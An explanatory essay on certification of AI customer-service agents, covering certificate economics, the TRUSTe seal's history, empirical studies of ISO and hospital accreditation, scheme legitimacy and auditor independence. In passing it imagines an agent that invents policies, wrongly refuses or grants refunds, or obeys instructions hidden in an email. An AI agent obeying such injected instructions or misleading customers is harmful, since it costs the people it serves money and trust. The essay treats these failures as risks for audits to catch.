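A certificate can count against its holder even when the audit passes sound vendors at a higher rate than unsound ones. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 vendors, 600 are sound. Two hundred apply for a certificate, 80 of them sound. The lax audit passes 76 of the 80 sound applicants and 72 of the other 120, so about half of the 148 certified vendors are sound. Among the 852 vendors without a certificate, 524 are sound, which is 62 per cent. The audit raised the share of sound vendors from 40 per cent of applicants to about half of certificate holders, but too few of the applicants were sound for this to bring the share up to that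 of uncertified vendors.

Unsound vendors might well be keener than sound ones to get certified. An established vendor with many satisfied clients gains little from a badge, whereas a vendor that buyers have little reason to trust gains a lot. The last row of the table suggests that this is not much of a problem if the audit is strict. But if only 10 per cent of applicants were sound, even an audit that caught nine in ten of the unsound ones would leave a certified vendor with roughly even odds of being sound.

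### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

So far the audit's strictness has been fixed, but whoever sets it usually wants to make money. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that can learn a product's quality and then decide what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

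Sellers might pay for a certificate even if it gives buyers almost no information. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the certifier reveals nothing. A product known to be good creates a gain of 1, and a product known to be bad creates a gain of 0. When buyers know only that half of products are good, any seller can earn one quarter. The certifier offers a certificate for one quarter, without testing the product. If buyers assume that a seller without a certificate must have the worst possible product, every seller except the very worst has to buy one, and each hands the entire one quarter it earns from the sale to the certifier. Buyers learn almost nothing, yet their assumption is correct because only the worst seller goes without a certificate.

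Certificates could become a poor guide to quality if purchasing departments refused to consider any vendor without one and never asked what it required. Vendors would have to pay for certification, and certifiers would have little reason to make the audit informative.

Celik and Strausz then drop the assumption that sellers know how good their products are. This fits AI agents, because a vendor may never have measured how often its agent makes up a returns policy. In their model, the monopoly certifier offers several certificates at different prices, and a seller's choice among them reveals everything the seller knew about its product. But the certifier holds back on tests that would give both sides new information, even when the tests cost it nothing. A good test offered cheaply to weak sellers would also attract strong ones, who are more likely to do well in it, so the certifier would have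 to cut the price it charges strong sellers. In the example with the price of one quarter, the certifier makes the most profit by doing no testing. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to produce new information.

These results apply to a monopoly certifier. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about quality. Several companies compete to certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, but they all issue the same certificate, which shows only that a firm passed, and each firm chooses its own certifier. The certifiers may therefore compete on price, speed or leniency.

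There is also a reasonable case for a simple pass mark. *Energy Star*, an American label for efficient appliances, is voluntary and shows only that a product met a standard, while the *EnergyGuide* label is mandatory on large appliances and gives exact figures. The economics paper *Coarse Grades* uses this contrast to argue that pass-or-fail grades can encourage firms to take part. A firm that expects a mediocre mark will stay out of a voluntary scheme that publishes marks, but it might join one that only requires a pass. The public could therefore learn more from a crude grade that most firms accept than from a precise one that only the best firms volunteer for.

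### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe began in California in 1997 as a non-profit that awarded seals to websites for their handling of personal data. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal, which cost a site up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman compared about half a million of the most popular websites to see whether those with seals deserved more trust than those without. He measured trustworthiness using data that neither shoppers nor TRUSTe had, from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

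Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 874 (94.6 per cent) were trustworthy by this measure, compared with 97.5 per cent of the roughly 528,000 sites without one. Sites with the seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman's condition for an informative certificate compares how often trustworthy and untrustworthy sites hold it. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the seal, against about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

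One possible explanation is that sites with seals were more complicated. A site that offers downloads and registration forms can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of text can. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads, and the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. The difference also remained after adjustments for a site's popularity and type of web address.

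A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Of the 287 sites in the sample that it had certified, 284 (99 per cent) were trustworthy. Edelman reports that industry sources credited its detailed evaluation of applicants, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But with only three untrustworthy BBBOnLine sites in the sample, the advantage was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, but also not significant. The detailed evaluation also made certification slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

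If shoppers had known all this, the TRUSTe seal should have become worthless and disappeared. Edelman suggests that it survived because some people are slow to learn or trust seals regardless. A seal that starts out on reputable sites gains a good reputation, and less reputable sites can then pay to use it. His historical figures fit this explanation. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 listed in January 2006. However, nobody had tested the early sites at the time, so he had to judge them by their later behaviour.

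TRUSTe required little of sites, as Lizzeri's theory would predict. The first rule on its list, that a site must let people unsubscribe from its emails, repeated a requirement of federal law. Enforcement also seems to have been light. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe would err in the other direction. It also disputed some of Edelman's examples of bad certified sites, saying that two had left the programme and a third had never held a seal but had appeared on the customer list through a database error. The first objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much email a site could send, so a site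 could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman, who disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct and don't read the rules.

TRUSTe defended itself by pointing out that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification, but buyers can learn very little about quality from a pass rate alone. If 92 per cent of applicants were sound, and the review passed 95 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, about 88 per cent would pass, and a site with the seal would be sound with probability 0.99. If only half the applicants were sound, and the review still passed 95 per cent of those but also 81 per cent of the others, about 88 per cent would again pass, but a site with the seal would be sound with probability 0.54. A buyer who hears that an AI certifier rejects one applicant in eight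 therefore also needs to know about the quality of those it certifies.

In November 2014, the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe's published rules had required every site with a seal to be recertified each year, but according to the complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe carried out no annual review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still described TRUSTe as non-profit.

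The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised consumers a yearly check that often didn't take place. It did not allege that the sites TRUSTe failed to review had mishandled anyone's data.

A second case followed in 2017, when New York's attorney general announced a $100,000 settlement with TRUSTe over its certification of children's websites. The programme had 32 customers, according to the law firm Hunton (2017). TRUSTe was supposed to scan their sites for software that illegally tracked children. According to the Madison County Courier's *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*, TRUSTe often left most or all of a customer's children's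 pages out of the scan. When it did find tracking software, it accepted the customer's word that the software was legal.

According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*, TRUSTe responded that the investigation concerned conduct before the FTC's final order and that the company had already begun to change its process. The article also illustrates how a certificate can benefit its holder. The attorney general had accused four companies of allowing tracking on their children's sites. Three paid a combined $835,000, while the fourth, Hasbro, belonged to TRUSTe's programme and paid no fine.

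TrustArc extended its TRUSTe seal to AI in March 2024 with a certificate for responsible AI, according to MediaNews4U. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* says the company's staff guide the applicant through the assessment, list the gaps, offer advice and templates for closing them, and then award the seal. TrustArc also promises an annual review, and Edelman's data give buyers good reason to ask how many of these reviews it has carried out. The data are twenty years old and concern websites, however, so they are not evidence that the AI certificate is bad.

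### Two ways for certification to fail

Edelman and the FTC found different kinds of fault, and Cihon and colleagues name both. Symbol-substance decoupling occurs when the certificate does not match what the firm does. Means-ends decoupling occurs when the firm meets every requirement but the requirements do not achieve the scheme's purpose.

The missed reviews left TRUSTe open to the first failure, since a site might have changed its practices years earlier and kept displaying the seal. The junk email is closer to the second failure, since a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still send its customers hundreds of messages a week.

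Our firm could fail in either way. Its release procedure might require two engineers to test every update, while in practice they sign the form without running the tests. Or they might run every test on a list that doesn't cover refunds. In both cases the firm is certified even though its agent gives away the bank's money.

The two failures need different remedies. For the first, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than rely only on the applicant's documents. They also want firms that fail an assessment to lose reputation or sales. These measures don't help with the second failure, because a stricter auditor would only make sure that engineers carried out the wrong tests more faithfully.

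Means-ends decoupling has several causes. A scheme may impose the same requirements in different circumstances. Cihon and colleagues imagine a rule that AI systems must use a particular dataset because it represents the population well. The rule becomes a handicap when somebody publishes a better dataset. A requirement may also shift a problem elsewhere. For example, a firm that has to cut wrongful refunds can make its agent refuse more customers who deserve refunds. Rigid rules can also prevent a firm from adopting a better solution that the people who wrote them hadn't thought of.

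Certification makes the world better only if firms change what they do and the changes work. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices tended to perform better. The paper also reports similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series on quality management. But the same correlations would appear if conscientious companies were already inclined to seek certification, adopt good practices and perform well.

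### Does certification make firms better?

Researchers can't easily test by experiment whether a certificate indicates quality, because companies decide for themselves whether to get certified. Usually the best researchers can do is compare certified firms with uncertified firms that looked similar before certification.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that joining ISO 14001 reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance with government regulations. To deal with self-selection, they accounted for each facility's past compliance and allowed for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to join. They estimate the effect on the facilities that joined, compared with how those facilities would have done without joining.

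They offer two explanations. Outside audits may discourage deliberate violations, and a management system may help a firm find violations it committed out of ignorance. They had no direct evidence for either. They also note that other voluntary environmental programmes had apparently struggled to improve their members' performance, so ISO 14001 may not be typical.

The expense and risk of certification may have helped keep unsound firms out. Setting up the management system and paying for the audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and an auditor might uncover violations that the firm would rather keep quiet. That risk falls mainly on firms with violations to hide, so c in the earlier model is higher for unsound firms than for sound ones.

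Two doubts remain. A new manager who cared about pollution might both seek certification and clean up the plant, and the plant's past records would not show the change in management. Regulators might also have inspected certified plants less closely and so found fewer violations. One state official told Potoski and Prakash that very few regulators would give certified facilities an automatic pass, which makes lighter inspection less likely but does not rule it out.

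In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to study the effects of ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. Firms that adopted the standard were afterwards far less likely to go out of business than similar firms that didn't. Among the survivors, sales, employment and payroll grew faster at adopters, according to the working-paper version.

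Levine and Toffel used propensity scores to address self-selection. They estimated each firm's chance of adopting ISO 9001 from what they knew about it, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had a similar chance. This removes differences recorded in the data but not unrecorded ones, such as an ambitious owner or a big contract about to be signed.

These results also don't show that the firms' products got better. Many customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could increase a firm's sales and help it survive even if its products stayed the same. That would be a good reason for our firm to get certified, but the bank would need other evidence of quality.

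Research on hospitals comes closer to measuring what the public wants. Hospital accreditation is a form of certification, since an outside body inspects the hospital itself. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a positive effect, five found none, and no study found that accreditation was harmful overall. Death rates and length of stay were the most common measures. The comparative studies that found lower death rates covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

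Counting studies in this way gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large, careful one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Self-selection is a problem here too. Some of the studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the standards, which avoids comparing volunteers with hospitals that stayed away. But a well-run hospital will probably comply more closely and also have a lower death rate, even if the inspections caused neither.

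If accreditation helps, it may not matter much who carries it out. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV, which also certifies firms against ISO/IEC 42001. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and the Joint Commission hospitals did better. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 24 comparisons between identical groups would produce about one such difference by chance. Since both groups were accredited, the comparison can't show whether either did better than hospitals with no accreditation.

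AI certificates are still very new for this kind of research. The earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are only now reaching three years, and AIUC-1 is newer. Potoski and Prakash could also use government records of violations at thousands of facilities. A similar study of AI agents would need a record of failures kept by someone other than the vendors.

Researchers could test every agent on the day its vendor applies for a certificate, along with a sample of agents whose vendors haven't applied. Comparing the agents that go on to pass with the rest of the market would show whether certified agents were better to begin with. A year later, the researchers could retest the certified agents and those whose vendors were still waiting for an auditor. If the certified agents had improved more, certification would be the likely reason, provided the wait depended on auditors' availability and not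 on how well prepared a vendor was. The researchers would have to keep their tests secret and make them different from the scheme's own, so that vendors couldn't improve their scores by preparing for the test.

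## What makes a certification scheme legitimate?

Future studies might show that certified AI agents leak less data than uncertified ones. The certificate would then be credible, meaning it is good evidence for what it states. People could still question the scheme owner's right to decide which agents are good enough. Suppose a scheme allows an agent to refuse one valid refund in fifty. An auditor can measure whether an agent stays within that limit, but not whether the limit is right. Customers who are wrongly denied refunds might have chosen a stricter limit if they had been consulted.

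A certification scheme is legitimate if it has the standing to set requirements and judge companies by them. This can mean that buyers, companies and the public accept the scheme's decisions, or that they have good reason to accept them. Surveys and sales figures can show whether people accept the decisions, but showing that they have good reason to requires an argument about who should decide and how.

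### How legitimacy and credibility come apart

A scheme that certifies facial recognition software for police forces might employ excellent testers and report error rates correctly for every group of people. But if police forces and software companies wrote the requirements, the testers might count how often the software picks the wrong face without considering whether officers should scan a crowd at a protest. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods could then believe every figure in the report and still deny that the scheme had the right to approve the software.

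The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, faced a similar problem when it studied private certification of police technology. It found little trust in police agencies or big technology companies, especially among the communities that police technology affects most, such as Black communities. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites the study in *Market Development* (2024) and calls gaining enough legitimacy and credibility a major challenge for AI certification. The Policing Project advised schemes to be open about how they work. Openness should help with residents who doubt the error rates but would do little for those who object to the scanning.

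The TRUSTe privacy seal was widely accepted but was weak evidence that a website deserved trust. Well-known companies displayed it, yet Edelman found that websites with the seal were less trustworthy on average than those without it.

### Why people accept a private scheme

Most research on the legitimacy of private schemes is about whether people accept them. The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by the norms of its society. He noted that an organisation can depart a long way from those norms and stay legitimate if nobody notices, a description that fits TRUSTe well.

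According to Suchman, people may accept an organisation because they benefit from it, because they think it does the right thing, or because they take it for granted. Our firm's sales director might support a certificate because it wins contracts, while a privacy campaigner might support it because it seems to prevent leaks. A purchasing clerk at the bank might ask for it only because the form has a box for ISO numbers. Suchman thought being taken for granted was the hardest kind of legitimacy to obtain and the most self-sustaining. This has a drawback for buyers, because the clerk will keep asking for the certificate whether or not it is any good.

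The political scientist Benjamin Cashore applied these ideas to forestry in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002). Schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests, cannot force anyone to comply. Their authority comes from the market, because suppliers have a reason to follow the rules when a retailer agrees to stock certified timber. A scheme therefore depends on groups that want different things from it. Landowners mostly want certification to be profitable, while environmental groups want it to protect forests. If the scheme relaxes its rules to attract landowners, it risks losing the environmental groups whose approval gives its label value.

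Cashore later worked with Steven Bernstein on how such schemes gain standing over time. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024), which proposes a kind of Fairtrade label for AI, summarises their answer as three steps: early support, then support so widespread that staying out becomes expensive, and finally political legitimacy. AI certificates could reach the second step quickly if enough banks refuse to buy from uncertified vendors. Our firm would then have to get certified even if neither it nor anyone else thought the requirements sensible.

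In *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black argued that different audiences judge a regulator by different criteria, such as whether it follows proper procedures, treats people justly, represents them democratically or gets results. What wins over one audience may alienate another. For example, a certifier that publishes every failed test might please researchers but frighten off vendors. Updating requirements every quarter might satisfy security experts but leave little time to consult anyone else.

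### When standing is rightful

The fact that people accept a certification scheme doesn't show that it deserves its standing. Political scientists developed a more helpful division, largely for the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on who takes part in decisions and legitimacy based on good results. Vivien Schmidt added the quality of the process in between, such as whether it is open, fair and efficient.

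Good results can sometimes make up for a lack of participation. Few shoppers know who wrote the efficiency limits for Energy Star, the American appliance label, and they have little reason to care. Almost everyone wants appliances that use less electricity, and according to programme figures quoted by NTIA, a typical household can save about $450 a year by choosing Energy Star products. But results can only justify a scheme to people who agree on what a good result is, and people disagree about how many fraudulent refunds an AI agent should let through to avoid refusing an honest customer. When a requirement settles such a disagreement, the scheme owner needs a better reason for its choice than its own expertise.

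Scheme owners can also promise participation more easily than they can arrange it. The Forum reports studies finding that industry groups are often over-represented in public comments on voluntary standards, which weakens the standards. If a scheme owner posts a 60-page draft online for comment, a firm can pay someone to spend a week on it, while a customer who lost £40 to a faulty chatbot will probably never hear of it.

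The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives equal power to three chambers. One consists mainly of environmental groups, another includes trade unions, workers and indigenous people, and the last represents industry. The chambers decide by consensus, which has caused difficulties but has also kept companies involved. Fairtrade France gives industry one of the 16 seats on its board, whereas Fairtrade's German and international organisations exclude it. FSC's arrangement is about as fair as any private scheme has managed, yet certified forests make up only 5 per cent of the world's forests.

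### Three hard cases

AIUC owns the AIUC-1 standard, runs the tests and issues the certificates, and it also sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer has good reason to want accurate certificates, because it pays when an insured agent goes wrong. Few other scheme owners lose money when they pass a bad product.

But an insurer that owns a standard has a financial reason to make it strict only about losses that lead to claims. Suppose one agent leaks a company's client list, and the company claims £500,000. Another agent wrongly refuses £20 refunds to 100,000 people. They lose £2 million between them, but hardly anybody sues over £20, so the insurer may pay nothing. AIUC-1 does have requirements on bias and wider social harm, but its owner may have much less financial reason to make them strict.

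AIUC-1 does well on Suchman's account of legitimacy, because vendors benefit from it and its joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, lends it the reputation of an old profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering "a promising step", though Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment. AIUC-1's claim to rightful standing is weaker, because the people who talk to certified agents appear to have no guaranteed say in what those agents must do. This hardly matters if the standard mainly helps companies and insurers price their own risks, but it does matter when a bank shows customers the certification as proof that its agent will treat them well.

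The EU's 2014 procurement directive offers a useful test for such certifications. A public authority may require a particular label from its suppliers only if the label has objectively verifiable criteria, was established through an open and transparent procedure, and has requirements set by a third party over which the applicant cannot exercise "a decisive influence". Intercom helped develop AIUC-1 and then obtained a certificate under it. Contributing technical advice is probably not decisive influence, but a buyer should ask how many of the contributors were also prospective customers.

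No single company owns ISO/IEC 42001, and national standards bodies agreed it through a settled procedure. But experts told the Forum that ISO has no rules on the make-up of national delegations, so industry can dominate them. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) add in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that people harmed by algorithms are rarely represented in the development of AI standards. Taking part in committee work for several years requires a great deal of time, which a tenants' association, unlike a large company, can't spare.

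Industry's defenders could reply that people who build AI systems know which requirements are workable, and that ISO/IEC 42001 settles few moral questions because it lets each organisation choose its own policy and objectives. This is true, but it means that those questions are settled where fewer people can see. Our firm, not the committee, decided that one wrongful refusal in fifty was acceptable. No customer attended the meeting where we decided this, yet the certificate gives the decision the credibility of an international standard.

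A government can instead bring the parties together itself. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which some of the largest AI companies committed to independent assessment of their safeguards. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess them or what independence requires. A government can claim to speak for the public, which neither AIUC nor an ISO committee can do. But when it invites mostly the companies that the rules will apply to, it may simply lend its authority to what they already wanted. The membership of California's working groups matters for the same reason. California wants mandatory AI audits, as do dozens of countries, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

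State backing can also disappear. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance for evaluating and auditing AI, but the order was no longer in force by early 2025. Germany's Blue Angel, an environmental label that is owned by a federal ministry and now also covers software, shows that a state label can last for decades. It helps that reducing a program's energy use is less controversial than deciding what a chatbot may say about an election.

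### Can an audit make a scheme legitimate?

People who promote certification sometimes suggest that a scheme earns its legitimacy through transparent, independent audits. Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An independent and competent auditor examined the firm and found that it met the standard.
2. The auditor published enough for outsiders to check the finding.
3. So outsiders have good reason to believe that the firm met the standard.
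4. If a scheme gives outsiders good reason to believe its findings, it has rightful standing to set the requirements.
5. So the scheme is legitimate.

The first two premises are often false in practice. If they hold, the third follows, at least for outsiders with the expertise to understand the report, but the fourth does not. A standard could require agents to refuse every refund request written in poor English. Even if excellent auditors checked this and published all their evidence, so that everyone was certain the certified agents complied, nobody would conclude that the scheme owner had the right to require it.

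An audit checks whether a firm meets a standard, so it can't show that the standard is good. Manheim and colleagues similarly argue that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to others. An auditor can find out whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted books, but regulators and the public should decide whether that is allowed. They compare this with a financial audit that finds a company insolvent, where the company is in trouble but hasn't failed the audit. They don't apply this division consistently, since they also want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before release.

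A certifier has to say yes or no, so someone has to decide what qualifies. Fairly Trained decided not to count fair use as permission to train on someone's work. Many musicians would call this obviously right and many AI companies would call it wrong, and auditing the training data can't resolve this disagreement.

One could try to repair the argument by also auditing how the standard was made. An auditor could read the minutes, count the votes and check whether anyone answered the public's comments. This would be well worth doing, because it would expose a scheme owner that claimed to have consulted patients but had consulted only three hospital managers. But the auditor would need a standard for fair participation, and somebody would have to defend that standard too. More auditing can't end this regress, which ends, if at all, with reasons that the affected people can accept or with a body,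 such as a legislature, that already has the right to decide.

A published audit can help people challenge a standard. If the report shows that our firm's agent passed despite wrongly refusing 2 per cent of valid refund requests, customers can see that the standard allows this error rate and complain that the limit is too lax. This supports the scheme's legitimacy only if someone has to answer the complaint and can change the limit.

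### What the critics say

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, doubts that certificates protect anyone. Its technology institute told NTIA that certifications generally show only whether a developer followed "a promised set of guidelines", usually written by the developer or an industry body. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) cites this among other comments expressing frustration with decades of self-regulation in technology.

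The description fits ISO/IEC 42001 well, because the firm chooses the objectives it is judged by. It fits AIUC-1 only in part. A company in the industry wrote the requirements, but our firm can't choose which attacks the testers try, so it could fail in ways it never anticipated. The unions' complaint is also more about power than accuracy. An employer could monitor its warehouse staff with software correctly certified as secure and accurate at measuring each person's speed, but the staff would still have had no say in whether anyone should time their toilet breaks.

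Other critics worry about "audit-washing", a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined in 2023 for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system's performance or risks. This can happen even when an auditor is honest and applies the criteria perfectly. NTIA concluded that regulators should require audits of designated high-risk systems where they have the authority to do so.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, examines more recent proposals. It warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Making an audit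 mandatory therefore does not by itself fix a poor choice of what to audit.

A scheme could protect companies in several ways. NTIA suggested that legislators could reward certified companies with some protection from lawsuits. If the requirements are weak, an injured customer would then lose a legal claim and get nothing in return. Certification can also keep out competitors, because a large developer can afford a cost that would bankrupt a start-up. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT has warned of such "regulatory moats", and of companies capturing the process. CDT also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, and may miss harms to civil rights.

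In CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy accept that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal reviews. They also stress that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. That disagreement is the best argument for CDT's position, because it means that a scheme owner who leaves out a risk is making a political choice as well as a technical one.

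### Boards, principles and public-interest labels

Manheim and colleagues want an independent board to set the standards for AI audits and keep revising them, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. A permanent board could respond when, for example, a chatbot becomes able to make payments, by which time a one-off committee would have finished its work. It could also reduce the confusion of having competing standards, which allows a firm to choose the easiest one to pass.

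They concede that a board would not by itself solve the problem of industry capturing the rules. They also insist that both those who benefit from AI systems and those harmed by them be represented in discussions of what auditors should examine. Yet their list of who should come together to create the board includes developers, auditors, regulators, government bodies and international agencies, but not the people harmed. This may be an oversight, but harmed groups are also easy to leave out in practice because they often have no organisation to invite.

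The ISEAL Alliance, a British-registered charity with members worldwide, has ten credibility principles for sustainability schemes. Under these principles, a scheme should assess companies reliably and impartially, make only truthful claims and be open about how it works. It should make a difference on the issues that matter most, create value for those who use it, measure its progress and keep improving. It should also collaborate with others and engage stakeholders. ISEAL's code of good practice adds more concrete requirements, such as policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and grievances.

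An AI scheme that followed ISEAL's principles would be better than most. The requirement to measure progress would by itself oblige the scheme owner to find out whether certified agents do less harm. The principles are weaker on who makes the decisions. ISEAL describes a credible scheme as one that "listens and learns", but a scheme owner can listen to warehouse workers and still side with their employer. FSC's chambers give workers and indigenous people votes, which are much harder to ignore than opinions.

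The Forum on Information and Democracy would give civil society control of its proposed AI label. A non-profit organisation would own the label, and half of the organisation's members would come from the Global South. Companies and governments could at most advise or hold a seat without the power to block decisions. To earn the label, a company would have to commit to human rights and treat its workers decently. Its product would need a purpose in the public interest, and the company would have to disclose where its data came from, let regulators and vetted researchers study the system, and involve affected people in the system's development.

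Of all these proposals, the Forum's has the strongest claim to represent the public, but the bank might learn little about safety from its certificate. The Forum leaves out criteria on cybersecurity and risk management, partly because practices change so fast. It argues that if affected people take part in developing a system, decisions about safety will already reflect the public interest. That seems too hopeful, because a panel of customers can say how much risk of a data leak they would accept but is unlikely to notice that the agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. The agent could therefore earn a legitimate label and still have a fault that empties someone's account.

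Nearly excluding industry could also backfire. The Forum discusses giving companies a "rather symbolic" role to keep their support, but large AI companies would presumably notice that the role was symbolic and might start a rival label. The Forum also raises concerns about competing labels and low public demand for responsible AI, whereas Fairtrade could count on shoppers who already cared about farmers.

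### What people make of AI labels

Public demand would be easier to build if labels clearly changed how people felt about AI products. In an encouraging early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, chosen to match the Swiss census. Labels increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. They eased worries about data, such as privacy, more than worries about the AI's performance.

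A label seems to reassure people least about performance. This is awkward for certifiers, because buyers of a customer-service agent need to know about performance at least as much as privacy. But the reaction may be sensible, since a company can keep a promise not to sell personal data, while nobody can promise that an agent will never make a mistake.

Later work is more mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but raised it among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification of the system, even though they understood verification seals least. A new scheme owner therefore can't count on its seal to create trust. It first needs a reputation or a partner that has one, which may explain why AIUC would want to work with the accountants.

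*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 people, including AI developers, users and interested non-experts, according to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*. The participants disagreed about whether companies should be able to label their own systems. One wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Participants also raised concerns that technical measurements on a label would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that people notice who issued a label and may skip the details they would need to understand what it proves.

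Research on financial advice software has also produced conflicting results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier studies, some of which found that labels had no effect on trust. Another found that labels raised trust in systems that seemed fairly untrustworthy, but had no effect once a system already seemed trustworthy enough. In a 2020 study of two large survey data sets, Todd and Seay found that about 71 per cent of investors who had used such software called professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. However, it is easy to say that certification is important, and people may say the same about terms and conditions that they never read.

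A label that raises trust is useful only if the certified product deserves that trust. Researchers could check whether people can tell a good label from a bad one by showing some participants a seal based on thousands of adversarial tests and others an equally attractive seal based on the company's own questionnaire, each with a short, accurate description. If both seals raised trust equally, scheme owners would have little commercial reason to pay for the tests.

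## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor paid by the company it audits can be independent enough to be useful, but probably not if the company also chooses the auditor and can replace it after a bad report. The best evidence comes from an experiment on polluting factories in India that changed who picked the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem lay less with the auditors than with how factories hired them.

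### Six things to check

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves independence undefined, but the bank can break it down into questions that have factual answers.

| Part of independence | What the bank could ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How much of the auditor's income comes from this firm, and does any of it depend on the result? | The firm is the auditor's largest client |
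| Choice of auditor | Who picked the auditor, and who can drop it? | The firm sounded out four auditors and hired the most encouraging |
| Earlier consulting | Did the auditor help to design what it is now judging? | The auditor wrote the firm's release procedure |
| Staff | Has anyone on the audit team worked for the firm, or applied to? | The lead auditor left the firm in March |
| Scope | Who decided which products and risks to examine? | The firm did, and it left out the voice version |
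| Conclusion | Can the firm change, delay or bury the findings? | The contract lets the firm approve the final wording |

In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the companies that build the most capable models, but they doubt that these limits would suit that field. It has so few potential clients that an auditor with five of equal size would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. A certifier of customer-service agents has many more potential clients, so it has less justification for depending on one.

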